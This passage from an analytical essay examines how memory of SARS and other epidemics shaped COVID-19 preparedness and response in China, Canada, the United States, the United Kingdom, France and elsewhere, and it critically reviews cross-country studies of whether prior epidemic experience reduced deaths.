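The reporting system had some success in 2013, when most of the early patients with H7N9 avian influenza were identified through its pneumonia category. Doctors had used that category rarely and unevenly before then. In March 2019 George Gao, head of China's disease control agency, said he was confident that nothing like SARS would happen again.

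### Wuhan, December 2019 to 20 January 2020

Zhang Jixian, one of the first doctors in Wuhan to raise the alarm, was a lung specialist who had examined suspected SARS patients in 2003. On 26 December she saw an elderly couple with an unusual pneumonia. She asked their son to have a scan, and it showed the same lung damage as theirs although he felt well. She reported the cases to her hospital the next day, and the hospital told the district disease control centre.

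On 30 December a laboratory report at another hospital wrongly identified a patient's virus as the SARS coronavirus. Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department, sent the report to colleagues, and Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned his former classmates in a private chat group. That evening the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices asking for information about similar cases and forbidding unauthorised disclosure. The notices leaked online within hours. The New York Times later reported that health authorities in Beijing learned of the outbreak from these leaks rather than from the reporting system, because hospitals had deferred to local officials, who kept the cases out of the system.

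A national team reached Wuhan on 31 December, four days after Zhang's report. Doctors had seen other unexplained cases earlier in the month, so a properly used system might have gained a week or two. But the longer delay came after Beijing knew, when the government took another 20 days to confirm that the disease was spreading between people. At the doubling time given earlier for COVID-19, an unchecked outbreak would grow roughly 25-fold over those 20 days.

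During those 20 days, officials limited what the public heard and what they themselves could learn. Wuhan announced 27 cases on 31 December and said there was no clear evidence of spread between people. Police reprimanded Li and others for spreading rumours, and state television reported the reprimands as a warning. Local officials at first counted only patients with a link to a seafood market, so they could hardly detect spread beyond it. They also failed to report infections among hospital staff, which in 2003 had been the clearest sign that SARS was contagious. The official total stayed at 41 for most of the week in which Hubei, the province around Wuhan, held its annual political meetings.

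National officials also contributed to the delay. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a professor in Shanghai let a colleague abroad post it. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. According to the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a private teleconference on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The government did not give the public a similar warning until 20 January.

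Some of the hesitation came from real uncertainty. Many early patients had links to the market, and H7N9, the most recent comparable scare, had come from live poultry markets and spread poorly between people. This explanation is much weaker after 13 January, when Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan, and it does not explain why police punished doctors.

Officials also had strong reasons to keep quiet. Their careers depended on superiors who disliked bad news, especially just before political meetings and the Lunar New Year. They could also use the law as an excuse, because only the national health authorities, or a province they had authorised, could announce an epidemic. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on television in late January that he could not release information without permission. So the reforms after SARS had given hospitals a direct way to report to Beijing, but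 had not given doctors or city officials any freedom to warn the public. The memory of SARS may even have encouraged the secrecy, since a rumour that SARS had returned was more likely to cause panic than one about an unfamiliar disease.

### The response from 20 January

Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist from Guangzhou, became famous in 2003 for disputing official claims about the cause of SARS and for saying publicly that the disease was not under control. On 18 January 2020 the National Health Commission sent him, at age 83, to Wuhan as head of an expert group. Two days later he said on national television that the new virus was spreading between people and that 14 health workers had caught it from one patient.

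Doctors in Wuhan knew about the spread before Zhong announced it. His reputation from SARS made the announcement credible, but he could make it only because the central government allowed it.

At 10 a.m. on 23 January the authorities sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. By the mayor's estimate, about five million had already left, mainly for the holiday. Transport stopped, public places closed and masks became compulsory. Hospitals were so full that many patients stayed at home, where they could infect their families. From early February, officials confined residents to their homes and moved patients and their contacts to hospitals and quarantine centres. Later that month, community workers went door to door to look for missed cases.

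Part of this response came from experience with SARS. Builders put up a 1,000-bed hospital in Wuhan in about ten days, using the design of Xiaotangshan, an emergency hospital that Beijing had built in a week in 2003. But no city of Wuhan's size was closed during SARS. The large shelter hospitals for mild cases, set up in exhibition halls and stadiums, were also new, because few SARS patients had needed them.

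By mid-April China had largely contained the epidemic, with about 82,000 recorded cases and more than 4,600 deaths, most of them in Wuhan. The true number of infections was much higher. A national antibody survey suggested that about 4.4% of Wuhan's residents had caught the virus, or roughly 500,000 people, ten times the city's official count, but the virus had not spread widely in the rest of the country. Mainland China's death toll in 2020 places it among the successes, but its slow warning was among the worst failures, and much of the resulting harm fell on other countries.

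The same political hierarchy helps to explain both the early silence and the later response. Before 20 January, local officials had more to fear from raising an alarm than from staying silent, but once the central leadership had declared the epidemic a priority, the greater danger for these officials was doing too little. SMU City Perspectives similarly argues that China's early mistakes were "hardly because China was incapable of response".

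### Lost means and unused means

Canada's means of responding to an outbreak had decayed or had never been finished. China had most of these means, but its officials had reasons not to use them. The table covers the three carriers of memory in each case.

| Carrier | Canada | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Law, agencies and budgets | Failed: the agency survived without much of its independence, expertise and stock | Failed until 20 January: local officials could bypass the duty to report |
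| Personnel | Partly failed: SARS veterans held senior posts, but the agency had lost specialists and its chief doctor had lost authority | Worked at first, but officials silenced or ignored the warnings |
| Public habits | Largely absent: SARS had stayed mostly inside Toronto's hospitals | Present, but of little use until the public knew of the danger |

Theresa Tam, Canada's Chief Public Health Officer in 2020, had worked on the federal response to SARS, and Zhang Jixian had worked on the response in Wuhan. Both countries therefore had experienced people available, as Taiwan did. But Tam's position, which still allowed her to advise, no longer included running the agency. Zhang could report to her hospital but had no power to warn the city. We cannot know whether Tam would have acted sooner with her predecessor's powers, because the risk ratings she received were reassuring.

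The public also played a part in China's response. After Zhong's announcement, people in Wuhan began wearing masks in large numbers, as people in Hong Kong had done earlier in the month. Hong Kong residents could read open reports about Wuhan from the start of January, while many people in Wuhan were still attending holiday banquets.

The remedies also differ. More money for masks, specialists and data systems would have helped Canada but done little for Wuhan, where the reporting system was already paid for. Wuhan's doctors needed legal protection for raising an alarm and a way to reach the public without being blocked by local officials. Witek and Schwartz suggest making a warning agency answerable to the legislature rather than the government of the day, or requiring a special majority to overrule its advice. Either might have protected Canada's agency from budget cuts and reorganisation.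 In China, where the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts, a similar change would give much weaker protection.

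## The United States, the United Kingdom and France: preparing from a different emergency

SARS killed one person in France and nobody in the United States or the United Kingdom. Officials in these countries had prepared for epidemics, but mainly with an anthrax attack and an influenza pandemic in mind. Some of those preparations were poorly suited to COVID-19. France had also lost most of its stockpiled masks, possibly partly because the last pandemic had been mild.

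### Two emergency laws

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news offices, and five people died. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and early treatment with antibiotics can protect people who have breathed in the spores. Health officials advised about 10,000 people, including postal workers, to take antibiotics, but their instructions kept changing. CDC first recommended 60 days of either of two antibiotics, later preferred one of them, and then offered another 40 days of treatment, with or without a vaccine.

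Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, traces the American law on emergency use authorization to this confusion. Congress passed it in 2004 as part of the Project BioShield Act, which also funded drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attack. The authorization law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permit unapproved products in a declared emergency. Congress extended the law to other hazards in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, and again in 2013, after the 2009 influenza pandemic. But much of the practical work still went into distributing medicine quickly. One programme, covering 72 metropolitan areas, aimed to get antibiotics to everyone who needed them within 48 hours, with postal workers delivering to homes.

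During the MERS outbreak, South Korean medical experts called for an American-style law, but they wanted it for tests. The government put the new procedure into its medical device rules, which meant it could cover test kits but not drugs or vaccines.

| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Founding crisis | Anthrax letters, 2001 | MERS, 2015 |
| Main failure | Confused advice on antibiotics | Late diagnosis and spread in hospitals |
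| Products covered | Drugs, vaccines and devices, including tests | Devices, mainly tests |
| First COVID-19 test authorised | 4 February 2020 | 4 February 2020 |
| Cases tested by 25 February | 425 | More than 35,000 |
| First public vaccinations | 14 December 2020 | 26 February 2021 |

Kim attributes the contrast to path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones. A crisis gives one group of specialists influence over a new law. They keep that influence, and each revision adds new threats without changing the law's original purpose. In the United States the specialists came from homeland security, and in South Korea they were epidemiologists. When South Korea widened its law in 2018 to include radiological emergencies, it again focused on detection.

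### Why American testing was slow

Kim's argument fits the dates, but Kim links the origins of two laws to two outcomes without tracing what American regulators did in February 2020. Kim acknowledges that researchers still need to study how the laws worked during the pandemic. The testing figures also slightly exaggerate the contrast, because the Daegu cluster had come to light a week before 25 February and South Korea had far more known contacts to test. Still, 425 was tiny for a country of about 330 million people.

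A manufacturing failure is an obvious rival explanation. The FDA authorised CDC's own test on 4 February, but Witek and Schwartz note that the first kits were faulty, which slowed mass screening. The fault had nothing to do with anthrax, but it did so much damage because laboratories had few alternatives. Hospital laboratories that had developed their own tests needed the FDA's authorisation before using them, and the FDA did not relax this requirement until 29 February. In South Korea, where regulators were approving kits from several companies, one bad kit would have mattered less.

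The FDA relaxed this requirement by changing its own policy, without needing Congress to amend the law, which counts against Kim's argument. It had also authorised tests under the same law during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2016 Zika epidemic, so the law's origin did not stop officials from using it for tests. A weaker version of the argument is more convincing: the founding crisis influenced what officials practised more than what the law allowed. American agencies had rehearsed delivering antibiotics to whole cities, but they had no arrangement with test manufacturers comparable to South Korea's.

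Witek and Schwartz put more weight on political disorder. In 2016 the Obama administration wrote a pandemic playbook that covered diagnostic capacity and buying protective equipment. Trump administration officials were briefed on it in 2017 but evidently did not use it in 2020. From January to August 2019 the federal government ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion. Agencies argued over who was in charge, and hospitals struggled to find out what equipment was available. A draft report was ready by October, which left little time to act on it before the real pandemic. These failures would probably have slowed the response whatever the origin of the emergency law.

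The same caution applies to vaccines. The FDA authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven weeks before South Korea began vaccinating. A law written for drugs and vaccines must have helped, but the American government had also paid companies to make doses before their trials ended. The United States also had a far worse epidemic, so delay would have done more harm there than in South Korea.

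During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US federal government distributed more than 85 million N95 masks and never replaced them. Witek and Schwartz attribute this failure to fading political attention. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security noted that demand had exceeded supplies in 2009 and warned of shortages of protective equipment in a future pandemic. Officials had therefore learned the right lesson from 2009, but nobody paid for new masks.

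### Britain's influenza plan

The United Kingdom's detailed pandemic strategy was for influenza. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Heather Hallett, a former judge, chaired the inquiry and could compel officials to give evidence.

British government planners used two main scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while any other new disease would cause 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. The health department had based the second scenario on SARS alone. By June 2023, COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the United Kingdom, over a thousand times as many as in that scenario. Officials had seonly one confirmed SARS case at home, which gave them little practice and encouraged them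 to expect that a new coronavirus would stay rare.

They also planned to handle the two kinds of disease in opposite ways. They expected basic contact tracing to end an outbreak like SARS. In its 2011 influenza strategy, the government judged that containment was almost certainly impossible. It planned to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, while encouraging healthy people to carry on as normal. Neither plan suited COVID-19, which could spread as widely as influenza but which governments could still slow by tracing and quarantine. The United Kingdom had no system for doing either on a large scale.

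Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the inquiry that giving up on prevention was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, though he had left it in place for 18 months before the pandemic. The two errors are also hard to separate. Influenza passes from one person to the next in only about three days, which leaves contact tracers little time. Planners who thought mainly about influenza therefore had some reason to doubt that they could contain a pandemic, and they applied the same doubt to COVID-19, which gave tracers more time.

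Hallett found that the mild 2009 influenza pandemic had given governments a false sense of security. The pandemic caused 457 recorded deaths in the United Kingdom. In an independent review, Deirdre Hine called the response "proportionate and effective" but warned that a more severe pandemic would have overwhelmed public health staff sooner.

This became visible in October 2016 during Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic with more than 950 participants. Officials relied on their memory of the 2009 response, which had never come under much strain, instead of consulting the written plans. The exercise's conclusion was that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. A board set up to correct the problems did some useful work but did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

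### Exercise Alice

The British government had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In Exercise Alice, held in London in February 2016, three imaginary patients arrived at hospital with symptoms of MERS. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had dealt with MERS the year before, and discussed its quarantine of about 17,000 people and its temperature checks at the border. They debated whether to order people into quarantine or ask them to isolate at home, and whether hotels could house them.

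The exercise produced 12 actions. They included:

- a MERS test, with a plan for increasing the number of tests;
- a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak;
- a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but did not do so. Christopher Wormald, its most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that officials had only partly completed some of them. They never produced the briefing paper or the plan for quarantine. The department had also suspended a study of quarantine in East Asia because it had other priorities. The Local Government Association, which represents local councils, did not learn that Exercise Alice had taken place until autumn 2022.

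Completing all 12 actions would not have prepared the country for COVID-19. The scenario was small, and a plan to expand testing is much less useful than laboratories and staff that can do it. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, the agency responsible for disease control, told the inquiry that the agency had never planned to carry out mass testing or tracing. It took a "large-scale" outbreak of such a disease to mean a few hundred cases.

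Hallett argues that a system that could expand quickly would clearly have been worth its cost. Two expert witnesses, Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, thought it unreasonable to expect a country to be fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale. These views are compatible, since the UK could have been much better prepared without being fully prepared.

The briefing paper, at least, would have cost almost nothing. In September 2020 the health department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood Asian responses. A government can learn from an epidemic in another country, and the participants in Exercise Alice had asked sensible questions about South Korea, but nobody had the job of finding the answers and acting on them. In South Korea's exercise of December 2019, by contrast, the laboratory team that ran the drill was also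 responsible for preparing the tests.

### France's masks after 2009

The French government began considering strategic medical stocks after the American anthrax letters. According to a French Senate inquiry, it decided to stockpile masks in 2005, when H5N1 avian influenza was spreading and there was no vaccine. It aimed for one billion surgical masks, mainly for patients and the people around them, and one billion FFP2 masks, the European equivalent of N95s, for health workers and others at high risk. By 2009 it had about 1.7 billion masks in total.

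Xavier Bertrand, the health minister when the stockpile was founded, also wanted the masks made in France. He recalled his Chinese counterpart warning him that China would supply itself first if an epidemic struck there. The government signed contracts with four French manufacturers.

During the influenza pandemic of 2009, France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered enough vaccine for 42 million people, but fewer than six million accepted it, and the pandemic turned out to be mild. Critics accused Bachelot of wasting €1 billion, according to The Irish Times' *France pays a high price for ignoring those who predicted a pandemic*. Members of the French National Assembly were told at a hearing in 2020 that the criticism had also covered the cost of masks.

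The French government placed its last large order for FFP2 masks in July 2009 and received the final deliveries in 2011. As the masks expired, officials destroyed them and bought no more. The stock fell from 700 million in 2010 to 380 million in 2013 and 700,000 in 2016.

Officials justified this by citing a 2011 expert opinion that narrowed the use of FFP2 masks and a 2013 policy that made employers responsible for protecting their staff. Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020) reject this explanation in *Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ*, the summary of the Senate inquiry. The expert opinion had explicitly recommended keeping FFP2 masks in the national stock, and the 2013 policy did not require the government to abandon that stock. The government also did not make sure that hospitals and other employers were buying their own masks.

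Surgical masks lasted longer, and France still had 754 million at the end of 2017. A new quality standard had come into force in 2014, but officials did not have the stock checked until 2018, when about 610 million masks failed. The director general of health ordered only 50 million replacements, with another 50 million if the budget allowed, and the minister was not told how small the stock would be.

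A draft expert report seemed to recommend a national stock of one billion masks. Before publication, the public health agency changed the wording at the director general's request to mention only a "need" for that number. By the end of 2019, France had 100 million usable surgical masks. Deroche and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the stock to one billion in October 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis. In the spring of 2020, many nurses and family doctors worked without adequate protection.

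The criticism in 2009 may have contributed to this decline. Terra Nova (2020), a French think tank, argues that SARS worked like a vaccine in Singapore and Hong Kong, whereas the 2009 pandemic turned some western European governments away from good habits. The timing supports this explanation for FFP2 masks, because purchases stopped soon after the controversy. An independent review published by Vie publique, a government information site, found that pandemic prevention had become a lower priority over the following decade.

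However, the evidence is circumstantial. Senators suspected that officials wanted to save money, which they might have wanted even without a scandal. The worst decision on surgical masks came nine years after the pandemic and followed a failed quality check. Canada also let masks expire, and ordinary neglect was enough to explain that. Criticism of the 2009 response probably made a large French stock harder to defend, while expiry dates and budget cuts explain the rest of the stock's decline.

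If so, France was an unusual case of atrophy. Officials remembered 2009 well, but many people had concluded from it that the government had prepared too much. That conclusion was unsound, because one mild pandemic is weak evidence of how severe the next will be. A precaution against a rare disaster will seem wasteful in most years even if it is a good investment.

### What transfers to a new disease

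In 2020 these countries benefited most from capacities that were not specific to one disease. Between 12 March and 15 April, French hospitals more than doubled their intensive care beds, although nobody had prepared them specifically for a coronavirus. Their staff were trained, and the government temporarily freed them from budget limits and much of the usual paperwork. The hospitals also had to postpone other care, and surgery fell by 50% to 80% in April and May.

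Germany had only nine SARS cases and no deaths, but it expanded COVID-19 testing much faster than France. Deroche and colleagues attribute the French delay partly to officials reasoning by analogy with influenza and so not foreseeing the value of mass testing. France's private laboratories had also invested too little in the necessary technology, and health agencies were slow to call on veterinary and research laboratories. Experience of SARS still played some part in Germany. Christian Drosten, the Berlin virologist whose team published an early COVID-19 test, had helped to identify the SARS virus in 2003.

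The virologist Philip Mortimer had recommended this sort of general capacity to the British government in 2003, after SARS. He warned against relying on quick fixes whenever a new threat appeared, and called for local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. All of these would have been useful against MERS, and most against COVID-19. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, England set up special centres for dangerous airborne diseases, but they had only eight beds between them.

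Britain's influenza strategy was less adaptable than officials claimed. They described it as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but no exercise had tested it against a pandemic of any other disease, and the government abandoned it almost at once in 2020. Wormald told the inquiry that the department had relied too much on plans and now thought more about flexible capabilities.

Specific preparation still helps when the next crisis resembles the last. South Korea's law on tests was narrower than the American one, but officials had practised using it for the most important task in February 2020. It did not help with vaccines ten months later. Governments that want both speed and breadth therefore have to practise with more than one kind of emergency, and pay for staff and supplies that may stand idle for years. France's masks would have been useful against almost any respiratory disease, but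 they were easy to cut after 2009.

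## Did countries with SARS experience do better? The cross-country studies

Several studies comparing many countries suggest that governments with experience of SARS or a similar epidemic acted about a week sooner against COVID-19 than others. The evidence that this experience saved lives is much weaker, mainly because most of the places that SARS hit hardest are close to China and have other things in common. New Zealand and Australia also kept COVID-19 deaths low, though they had only seven SARS cases between them and no SARS deaths.

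### Attention in January 2020

Ru and colleagues first tested whether people still remembered SARS. They compared Google searches in 178 places from 20 to 31 January 2020, when most had no known COVID-19 patients. Google scores each place from 0 to 100 by the share of its searches that contain a given word. The average score for "SARS" was 2.6. After adjusting for income, population, trade with China and known COVID-19 cases, places that had recorded SARS cases scored 5.8 points higher than the rest, and places with SARS deaths scored 14.4 points higher. Searches for "coronavirus" followed the same pattern.

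The result for SARS deaths depends on only ten places: Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Vietnam, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Canada, France and South Africa. Mainland China, where Google is blocked, is not in the sample. South Korea had no SARS deaths, so it is in the comparison group, and its experience of MERS is not counted.

The gap remained when Ru and colleagues left out Asian countries. But outside Asia only Canada, France and South Africa had SARS deaths, and the last two had one each. Three countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

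### How quickly governments acted

In the second part of the working paper, Ru and colleagues followed each of 142 places from its first confirmed COVID-19 case until its government adopted the strictest form of six measures, such as closing all schools or banning international travel. They estimated how strongly a rise in cases increased the chance that a government would act. Their figures for school closures imply that each doubling of cases raised the daily chance of closure by about 50% in most places and by about 150% in places with SARS deaths. The pattern was similar for the other five measures and held outside Asia.

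This finding is narrower than a claim that these countries responded faster. A government could wait for weeks while cases were few, close everything once they surged, and still appear highly responsive. That may be why the result holds outside Asia even though two of the three countries that produce it there, Canada and France, were slow in early 2020. The analysis also leaves out most of what Taiwan and South Korea did well, because checking flights, approving tests and tracing contacts do not count as strict closures. Doing these things well made some closures unnecessary.

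Tsuei measured speed more directly, using the date of each government's first policy, in a study of 846 policies across 178 health systems. A system counted as experienced if it had recorded any cases of SARS, MERS, Ebola or the 2009 influenza in the previous 20 years. Tsuei compared countries within the same WHO region and controlled for income, health spending, corruption, the government's political leaning and the date of the first COVID-19 case. Experienced systems introduced their first measures about six to ten days sooner than the others, and the average delay was 54 days. The difference appeared for surveillance, distancing and travel rules but not for individual measures.

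At the doubling time given earlier for COVID-19, an unchecked outbreak grows to between two and a half and five times its original size in six to ten days. A first policy rarely stops an outbreak alone, so the real benefit was probably smaller.

Tsuei also expected larger and more recent epidemics to have a stronger effect, but neither size nor recency made a clear difference. When Tsuei added these two variables to the analysis, the effect of having had an epidemic was no longer statistically significant. This is partly because only about 40 health systems had had an epidemic, too few to separate the effects of three closely related variables. The finding on recency therefore neither supports nor refutes the theory of atrophy.

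The 2009 influenza pandemic is a more serious problem. That virus reached most of the world, so it is odd that so few systems counted as experienced. Some of the comparison group had probably faced it too. When Tsuei left influenza out, the results were at best borderline significant.

Both studies have weaknesses, but they used different measures of speed and both partly accounted for geography. Ru and colleagues kept their findings on attention and speed in the 2021 published version, and added that people in countries with SARS experience followed distancing rules more closely. SARS experience therefore probably had a modest effect on speed, though its size is uncertain.

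### Did fewer people die?

The working paper by Ru and colleagues also compares outcomes. From March to May 2020, places without SARS deaths had 59.2% more confirmed COVID-19 cases per head and 24.6% higher mortality, measured as deaths per confirmed case. That measure rises when a country tests too few people. Both figures compare raw averages, not adjusted for age, wealth or anything else. The working paper also presents the same percentages as reductions in places with SARS deaths, which is a different claim, because if one group has 59.2% more cases, the other has 37% fewer. The abstract of the published version makes no claim about cases or deaths.

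Chang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, related weekly COVID-19 deaths in 2020 to 21 national characteristics, including population, age, income, tourism, trust in government and the number of SARS cases. They compared countries separately for each week and averaged the results. In the version with the most controls, which covers 91 countries, more SARS cases went with fewer COVID-19 deaths (coefficient −0.332).

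The meaning of that number depends on how the team measured SARS experience. They describe the variable as the number of cases, but its average across 99 countries is only 0.595. China's 5,327 cases alone would bring the average to about 54. So the variable is almost certainly the natural logarithm of one plus the number of cases, which is how the team transformed deaths.

For Taiwan, with 346 SARS cases, the logarithm of 347 is 5.85. Multiplying by −0.332 gives −1.94, and the exponential of −1.94 is 0.14. The model thus implies that Taiwan's weekly deaths were about 86% lower than those of an otherwise identical country without SARS. The same calculation for other countries gives some strange results:

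| Place | Probable SARS cases | Implied reduction in COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 346 | 86% |
| Canada | 251 | 84% |
| United States | 27 | 67% |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 41% |
| South Korea | 3 | 37% |

It is hard to believe that 27 SARS cases, none of them fatal, prevented two-thirds of American COVID-19 deaths. Canada's figure is also hard to reconcile with its slow response. The model probably credits SARS with the effect of some other advantage shared by the places SARS hit hardest. The 21 country characteristics in the model do not include region of the world.

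The result also looks more precise than it is. Chang and colleagues tested whether the weekly coefficients differed from zero on average, and found a very strong result across 49 weeks of data. But the countries and their SARS histories were the same every week, so the weeks were not independent tests. In the first weeks of the pandemic, SARS experience was associated with more cases and deaths, probably because China was then the centre of the outbreak. Chang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations.

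### Countries close to China

Pablos-Méndez, Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality*, show how much the answer depends on geography. They studied COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 in countries with at least a million people, and recorded only whether each country had ever had a SARS case. Their main model covers 133 countries and adjusts for median age, obesity, democracy, political stability, the strictness of COVID-19 rules and the timing of stay-at-home orders.

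The table converts their coefficients into percentages. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Analysis | Deaths in countries with SARS cases, compared with others | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 8% lower | 70% lower to 182% higher | Not significant |
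| After adjustment | 51% lower | 72% to 15% lower | 0.012 |
| After adjustment, allowing for similarity within regions | 51% lower | 81% lower to 23% higher | 0.118 |

The first two rows differ because of which countries SARS reached. Air travellers carried it mostly to rich countries with many international passengers, and these countries also tend to have older populations. They had more COVID-19 deaths for reasons unrelated to SARS, so the protective association appears only when countries with SARS cases are compared with others of similar age and health.

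The third row matters more because it accounts for similarities between neighbouring countries. An ordinary regression treats 133 countries as 133 separate pieces of evidence, but neighbours trade with the same partners, receive the same travellers, watch the same news and often copy each other's rules. If ten neighbours all do well, their success may have a single shared cause. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues therefore treated regions as groups. The estimate stayed the same, but its range of uncertainty widened to include no effect.

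This problem especially affects SARS experience because about 94% of SARS deaths occurred in Asia, nearly all of them in or near China. People there had other reasons to worry about Wuhan, and many were already used to wearing masks. In Pablos-Méndez and colleagues' data, searches for "face masks" rose in East Asia and the Pacific at the end of January 2020, but in Europe and North America only in March and April. The gap remained after they allowed for the date of each country's first case. It could have come from memories of SARS or closer attention to China.

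Death rates divide more neatly by region than by SARS experience. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues compared "the West", meaning the European Union, the United States and Canada, with "the East", meaning WHO's South-East Asia and Western Pacific regions. The median country had 684 deaths per million in the West and 6.0 in the East. Norway had the lowest rate in the West, at 81.5. (One passage of the article gives the Western median as 68.4, which must be a misprint because it is lower than Norway's rate.) The three highest rates in the East were 85.3 in Indonesia, 82.4 in the Philippines and 49.1 in Myanmar. Myanmar had no SARS cases, while the Philippines had 14 and two deaths. Almost every country in the East therefore had a lower death rate than Norway, whether or not it had experienced SARS.

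SARS may still have had an effect, because a p-value of 0.118 means the data are too weak to settle the question. Two choices in the analysis may also have hidden part of a real benefit. The team removed Thailand and Mongolia as outliers, although both had recorded SARS cases and had very few COVID-19 deaths in 2020. They also adjusted for the timing of stay-at-home orders. If SARS helped governments by making them act sooner, this adjustment would remove some of the effect the analysis was meant to measure.

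Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Why were some countries more successful than others*, found the opposite association in a sample of 80 countries. Those with past epidemics lost more years of life to COVID-19. But Chen and colleagues counted Zika and Ebola as well as SARS and MERS, which put 58% of the countries in the experienced group. Zika spreads mainly through mosquitoes, and its largest outbreaks were in Latin America, where Peru, Mexico, Colombia and Brazil later had some of the heaviest losses from COVID-19. Governments learn little about isolating people with a respiratory disease from controlling mosquitoes. So the result probably reflects the pandemic's severity in Latin America more than any harm from experience. Chen and colleagues also concluded that a fast response helped whether or not a country had been through an earlier epidemic.

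### New Zealand and Australia

SARS experience was not necessary for a very good result against COVID-19. New Zealand had one SARS case and Australia had six. Chang and colleagues count 25 COVID-19 deaths in New Zealand and 909 in Australia by the end of 2020, or about 5 and 37 per million people. Taiwan's rate was only 0.3 per million, but Hong Kong's had already reached about 15 by October. PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, reported during 2020 that New Zealand had the lowest COVID-19 death rate in the OECD, which includes South Korea.

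*Potential lessons from the Taiwan and New Zealand health responses* (Summers, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compared the two up to August 2020, when both had eliminated local transmission. Taiwan had recorded 20.7 cases per million and New Zealand 278.0. The researchers attributed Taiwan's advantage to public health infrastructure that existed before the pandemic and allowed a fast, coordinated response. Some of them came from Taiwan's health authorities and so had an interest in this conclusion, but it is consistent with the dates of Taiwan's measures.

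New Zealand had more time to prepare than Taiwan, since its first case came on 28 February, 38 days after Taiwan's (University of Otago, 2020). By then, events in China, South Korea and Italy had made the danger obvious, so New Zealand could learn from them without having experienced SARS. It still needed a strict national lockdown in late March, which Taiwan avoided. *New Zealand could learn from Taiwan despite avoiding high death rates* (Research Professional News) reports that the study found New Zealand's pandemic plan lacked features that might have made the lockdown unnecessary. The researchers recommended a dedicated national public health agency, which Taiwan had founded in 1999.

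The main benefit of Taiwan's preparation, compared with New Zealand's response, may therefore have been less disruption. The two countries' deaths differed by about five per million, but New Zealand confined most people to their homes for weeks. Studies that count only deaths miss this benefit.

Most of Australia's COVID-19 deaths in 2020 came from a single wave in Melbourne in the middle of the year, which began when the virus escaped from quarantine hotels. The city then spent months under lockdown until local transmission stopped. Australia's death rate was higher than those of Taiwan and Hong Kong, but far below the Western median of 684 per million.

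Patel and Sridhar (2020), in *We should learn from the Asia–Pacific responses to COVID-19*, attribute the region's success mainly to urgent action to eliminate local transmission. This explanation fits New Zealand and Australia better than memories of SARS do. In Taiwan the two explanations overlap, because SARS was one reason the government acted urgently. They differ on whether a government needs a previous epidemic to act urgently, and New Zealand's example suggests that it does not.

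### Israel and the four Asian cases

Feitelson, Plaut and colleagues (2022) viewed experience more favourably in *Learning from others' disasters?*, which compared Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea with Israel during the first six months of the pandemic. All five are fairly small and densely populated, with advanced economies, central governments and few points of entry. Israel had not been through SARS or MERS, but it had plenty of experience of other emergencies, and rocket attacks had led it to reorganise its emergency services. It also had good relations with all four Asian governments, so it could have learned from them.

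Israel had 41.2 deaths per million, against 5.61 in South Korea and 0.29 in Taiwan, although its first case came a month later and it imposed the harshest restrictions of the five. Its population is also much younger than Taiwan's or South Korea's, so based on age alone it should have had fewer deaths. Feitelson and colleagues concluded that the four Asian governments had learned from their own epidemics, while Israel had not learned from its other emergencies or from epidemics abroad. They also noted that more than 100 countries declared a constitutional state of emergency but none of the four did, apparently because their epidemic laws were already adequate.

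The comparison is useful because it examines laws and institutions as well as counting SARS patients. But its control group is a single country without SARS or MERS, so the result depends largely on which country was chosen. New Zealand also has a central government, an open economy and few points of entry, though it is not densely populated. If it had replaced Israel, experience would have looked much less important. Infection rates also complicate the comparison, because Singapore had 7,893 infections per million, far more than Israel's 4,356, mainly because of outbreaks in migrant workers' dormitories.

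### Trust, borders and age

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, looked for other explanations in data from 177 countries up to September 2021. They analysed infections per person and the share of infected people who died separately, using estimates that correct for missing cases and deaths. After adjusting for conditions such as climate, income and age, they found no meaningful link between official preparedness scores and either outcome. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

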